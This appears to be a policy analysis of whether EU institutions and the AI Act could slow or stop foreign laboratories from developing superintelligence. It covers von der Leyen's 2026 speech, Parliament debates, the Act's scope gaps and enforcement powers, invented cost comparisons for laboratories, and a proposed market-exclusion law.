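In her address of 16 September 2026, von der Leyen spoke more strongly about advanced AI than any Commission president had before, but she did not propose a ban. She offered to bring the major laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* that the phrase came from an essay that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published four days earlier. Amodei wanted rival laboratories to slow down together, let outside evaluators work inside them, and seek an exemption from American antitrust law so that they could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed the same day, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not.

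Von der Leyen reasoned that if the people developing the technology think it is time to slow down on self-improving models, "then we should be too". This makes European policy depend on what the companies say they want, and Zuckerberg had just argued against slowing down. She gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. The Commission has something to offer them because it enforces EU competition law, which a pact among rivals to hold back their products could breach. But a laboratory that preferred to carry on could decline the invitation.

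Von der Leyen also described the AI Act as "a crucial piece" of the guardrails and proposed working with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on evaluating models, verification and early warning. Two months later, the Commission's scientific and ethics advisers took a firmer line in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, calling safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing AI as well as deploying it. They would let low-risk applications advance quickly but require stronger testing and human oversight for deployments that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies that make it.

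MEPs were divided over the speech. According to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026), sceptics noted that most leading developers are based outside Europe. A European ban would face the same difficulty. Benifei was more confident. Euronews' *EU has 'the power' to lead on 'global treaty on AI'* (2026) reported that he had said the day before the speech that the EU has "the power" to lead on a global treaty.

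The Parliament was still divided when it debated global AI governance on 22 October. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that members from several parties wanted an agreement that included the United States and China. Lagodinsky called for a "strategic AI restraint treaty", similar to arms control treaties. The German conservative Axel Voss proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and compulsory testing of AI systems before they enter the market.

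They agreed much less about rules within the EU. The Green MEP Alexandra Geese said that technology "cannot be governed by a blog post", referring to Amodei's essay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped steer the AI Omnibus through the Parliament, replied that Greens and Socialists were living on a "different planet" if they wanted more regulation while European developers fell behind. The Commission defended its withdrawal of a planned law on liability for harm from AI, which member states had been reluctant to pass. Getting those governments to accept a ban on superintelligence would be far harder.

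On 12 November the Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Most of it concerns the use of AI in EU institutions and elections. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reported that the Parliament also wants the EU to lead the way to an international agreement, similar to the one on nuclear non-proliferation, for technologies that affect security and society worldwide. EUbusiness' *MEPs call for scrutiny of AI impact on democracy* (2026) adds the qualification that safeguards must not unnecessarily hamper innovation or competitiveness.

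The idea had been in the text from the start. The Greek conservative who drafted it, Emmanouil Kefalogiannis (2026), compared AI with mid-twentieth-century nuclear technology in his draft report on the institutional aspects of AI. He concluded that the world needs a dedicated convention or treaty, negotiated in good time, to prevent systemic risks and secure democratic accountability. The draft lists chatbots' false statements and job losses among the systemic risks, but mentions neither superintelligence nor a prohibition. In April, Kefalogiannis presented the draft to members of national parliaments at a meeting on a possible convention, which the European Parliament announced in *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026).

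The resolution is not binding, so the Commission can ignore it. Its model, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, is also awkward for the campaigners because it did not ban nuclear weapons. It recognised five states that already had them, including the United States and China, and obliged the other members never to acquire any. A similar AI treaty would bind the countries that have no leading laboratory and leave the United States and China, which do, free to continue.

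## Whether EU market rules could stop a foreign laboratory

The EU can regulate American and Chinese companies that sell AI to Europeans without a treaty. Its AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Most foreign companies must first appoint a representative inside the EU, under the amended text compiled by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, offering a model for download or building it into an app counts as placing it on the market. OpenAI therefore has to follow the Act if it wants customers in the EU. But the campaigners want to stop OpenAI from developing superintelligence, long before it has one to sell.

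### Development falls outside the Act

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also excludes AI built solely for scientific research and AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes. The Act would therefore not apply to a laboratory that trained a superintelligence only for the Pentagon.

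Article 5, the list of prohibited practices, has a similar gap. It forbids companies to sell, put into service or use certain kinds of AI, but it does not forbid building them. In 2026 the EU added two bans, on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. A company can break these rules unintentionally if its system's design or capabilities make such images a foreseeable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Since these bans depend partly on what a system can do, a ban on selling superintelligence would fit the list fairly well.

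The history of the two bans is also encouraging for campaigners. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained neither. MEPs and national governments added them during negotiations, and they took effect on 2 December 2026. The Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). So MEPs can add a prohibition to a law the Commission has proposed, and the process can take about a year. The Commission must also review the list of prohibitions annually, though it cannot extend it without the Parliament and the member states. Superintelligence would be harder to ban because the ban would face more lobbying, whereas hardly anyone lobbies for child abuse images.

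A new entry worded like the others would still leave a Californian company free to build a superintelligence.

### The closest thing to a brake

The Act imposes stricter duties on companies whose models have "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has this risk. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. It must also test the model, protect it from theft, report serious incidents, and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice.

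The code goes further than the Act's wording. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that signatories promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. The code lists the ability to automate AI research, one of the campaigners' precursor capabilities, as a source of such risk. A signatory could therefore, in principle, have to stop a project halfway, but the company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the duty only concerns models that the Act covers.

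It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company, such as one a laboratory uses to design its next model. Pistillo thinks the Act could apply, because laboratories rarely use a model on its own. They build it into a larger system, such as a coding agent with access to their computers. Under recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a company that puts its own model into its own system and starts using that system has placed the model on the market.

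The laboratory could reply that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before their release, and that Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo answers the first argument by distinguishing scientific research from research that serves a product, as EU chemicals law does. Under this distinction, training a small, deliberately deceptive model to study deception would be scientific research, but using an AI to improve next year's commercial model would not, and would lose its exemption once the system was in service.

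Even if a court accepted all this, there would have to be some link to Europe. That link might be staff in a Paris office using the system, or using research it produced in California. A laboratory could avoid both by keeping the system and its results away from its European offices. California's own law, SB 53, is clearer about internal use, since it expressly requires large developers to manage the catastrophic risks that come from it.

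Most models do not stay internal for long, so the Act usually ends up applying to them. Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones. But a superintelligence could do a great deal in two months, and its owner might never need to sell it.

### Powers, fines and 36 staff

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and evaluate it. Under Article 93 it can then request that the company reduce the risks, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for prohibited practices is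 7% or €35 million. The 2026 amendments also allow daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, but only for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly.

After OpenAI's agents had caused several incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded companies of these powers, saying that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would take the model away from Europeans but would not oblige the developer to delete it or to stop training its successor.

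So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In November the Commission sought more details from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) asked EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. It also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and called for the EU to be able to check their claims about computing power. That will be difficult with the present staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

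### What a laboratory would choose

In this invented example, an American laboratory turns over €40 billion a year worldwide, 20% of it in the EU. Half of its EU revenue is profit, so leaving the EU would cost it €4 billion a year. Its managers see a 10% chance of building a superintelligence worth €1 trillion, so they value the programme at €100 billion. If investors value the company at 20 times its annual profit, €100 billion is equivalent to €5 billion of profit a year.

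Meeting the EU's safety duties for all its models costs the laboratory €0.1 billion a year, and training a separate European model costs €1 billion. If it kept a superintelligence out of Europe and sold an older model there instead, it would also lose €1 billion. The Commission imposes the maximum fine once a year and takes no other action. The table compares today's duties with two possible new laws, one that bans selling superintelligence in the EU and one that bars any company developing it anywhere from the EU market. Under the new laws, the laboratory would have to give up its superintelligence programme to comply everywhere.

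| Invented annual cost, € billion | Today's safety duties | Ban on selling superintelligence | Ban on companies that develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| Separate EU version | 1 | 1 | Not possible |
| Leave the EU | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pay the fine | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

A foreign laboratory complies with the EU's current duties worldwide, which is known as the Brussels effect. If the EU bans the sale of superintelligence, the laboratory can sell Europeans its older model and continue its research. A ban on developers would prevent it from doing both, but the laboratory would rather pay the fine than stop. Even if the EU shut it out of the market, it would leave Europe rather than end the programme, which is worth more to it.

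The result changes if the managers see only a 5% chance of success. The programme is then worth €2.5 billion a year, and giving it up is cheaper than paying or leaving. A European ban might therefore stop a laboratory whose managers doubt it will succeed, but the people who run the leading laboratories tend to be optimistic about their chances.

Another imaginary laboratory is Chinese and publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Its annual turnover is €2 billion, 2% of it from the EU. Half of that EU revenue is profit, so the laboratory makes €20 million a year there. It would leave the EU rather than spend €50 million on complying or pay a fine of up to €60 million under today's duties. The Commission would struggle to collect the fine anyway if the company had no assets in Europe.

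The Act does not exempt open models with systemic risk. But nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it, so the Commission would have to pursue European companies that build products on it. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, whoever builds the model into a European product takes over the developer's duties. Tencent, for example, has excluded the EU in the licences of some of its open models.

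### Bradford's conditions in the two cases

The American laboratory meets Bradford's market-size condition as long as the EU only requires testing and paperwork. It may not meet the condition if the EU requires it to give up superintelligence, because it would lose much more by complying. For the Chinese laboratory, the EU market is too small in either case.

The EU has the legal powers to regulate both, but only 36 evaluators to do the work. It could adopt the strictest rule in the world. The main problem is the fourth condition, that the target cannot move away. European customers will not move, but the research already takes place in California and China.

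The last condition, that splitting the product by region is costly, is only partly met for the American laboratory. Training two versions of a model is expensive, so a duty that changes how the laboratory trains models will probably take effect worldwide. But blocking European users from a finished model costs very little. The Chinese laboratory cannot easily split its product, because published weights cross borders freely. This would favour the Brussels effect if the laboratory had enough European revenue to care.

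### What companies and governments have done

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung wrote *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) when the Act was still a draft. They expected parts of the Act to spread both through companies and through foreign laws, and thought the effect on companies was most likely among large American firms selling "high-risk" systems. They also reasoned that a company is less likely to make two versions of a system if the EU's rules affect an early stage of production.

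The code of practice offers some support for this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in the summer of 2025, and Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and no major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. It is hard to tell how much the signatures changed, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their own safety policies before the code existed.

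Companies have also delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July. Apple withheld its AI features from European iPhones until the spring of 2025, and Meta's licences barred European companies from using some of its Llama models. Privacy and competition law caused most of these delays, rather than the AI Act. Each company kept developing its product and selling it elsewhere, and could do the same with a superintelligence.

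Foreign legislators have borrowed some of the Act's ideas. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has special duties for "high-impact" AI and for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. In 2024 Brazil's Senate passed a bill based on levels of risk. But Japan chose a law without penalties, and Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. The EU has also postponed its own rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which makes them a less attractive model. Even if other countries copied the Act, they would not be banning the development of superintelligence.

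### A law against the company

To close the gap, the EU would have to regulate the company instead of the product. It could forbid any firm to sell AI in Europe if the firm or an affiliate is developing superintelligence anywhere in the world. The sanction would have to be exclusion from the market, since the hypothetical American laboratory would willingly pay a fine. The EU would also need a way to find out what happens in a data centre in Texas. European regulators already inspect medicine factories in India and China before their products can enter the EU, and the law could similarly require AI laboratories to admit inspectors or lose access to the market.

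EU law already takes some account of what companies do abroad. Companies may not sell cosmetics in the EU if they relied on new animal tests to prove them safe, wherever the tests took place. From December 2027 they may not sell goods made with forced labour. But these rules exclude products that were themselves made or tested in the prohibited way, whereas the new law would exclude a harmless chatbot because its maker was doing separate, dangerous work.

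The exclusion might then not count as a market rule. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is based on Article 114 of the EU's treaty, which covers the internal market and does not require member states to be unanimous. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a ban on tobacco advertising because this article does not give the EU a general power to regulate. Trade policy might be a safer legal basis, and it also allows majority voting. But if the court regarded the exclusion as a foreign-policy sanction, any member government could veto it.

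World Trade Organization (WTO) rules look like a smaller obstacle. They let a country restrict services when this is necessary to protect public order or human life, as long as it does not use the restrictions to favour its own companies. This condition caused trouble for the United States when it banned online gambling from abroad, because its law seemed to let domestic firms take online bets on horse races. An EU ban would therefore have to apply to French and German laboratories too, but Europe would lose little by this while it has no leading laboratory. The WTO's appeal body has not worked since 2019, so a dispute might never reach a final ruling.

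American retaliation is the more serious danger. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict chip exports to countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. That December, his trade representative named SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral among the European firms that could suffer. These threats were responses to taxes, fines and ordinary regulation, and expelling Google or Microsoft would provoke a much stronger response. American companies also provide most of Europe's cloud computing. Uuk notes that Brussels hopes for more cooperation now that the Democrats have won both chambers of Congress, but a president can impose many tariffs without Congress.

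### When the lever would be strongest

The same dependence gives the EU some of its influence. Google earns far more in Europe from advertising and cloud services than from selling AI models. If the exclusion covered all of these, Google would lose much more than a company that sells only AI, and its shareholders might well prefer to give up superintelligence. Smaller laboratories need investors to pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives. Those investors expect worldwide sales, so a credible threat of exclusion from the EU market could make it more costly for the laboratories to raise money before the law took effect.

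Other legislators could add to the pressure. Suppose countries accounting for another 20% of the imaginary American laboratory's turnover adopted the same exclusion, and its profit margin there was the same. Leaving all these markets would cost it €8 billion a year, so it would give up a programme worth €5 billion. Its managers would carry on only if they saw more than a 16% chance of success. By then the EU would be leading something close to the coalition that ControlAI wants, and the coalition's members would need the same willingness to confront the United States.

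A laboratory that believes it is months away from superintelligence will not worry much about losing European subscriptions, and it may not worry at all if the US government is paying for the work. The EU would have more influence years earlier, while the laboratory still needs customers and investors to pay for its next data centre.
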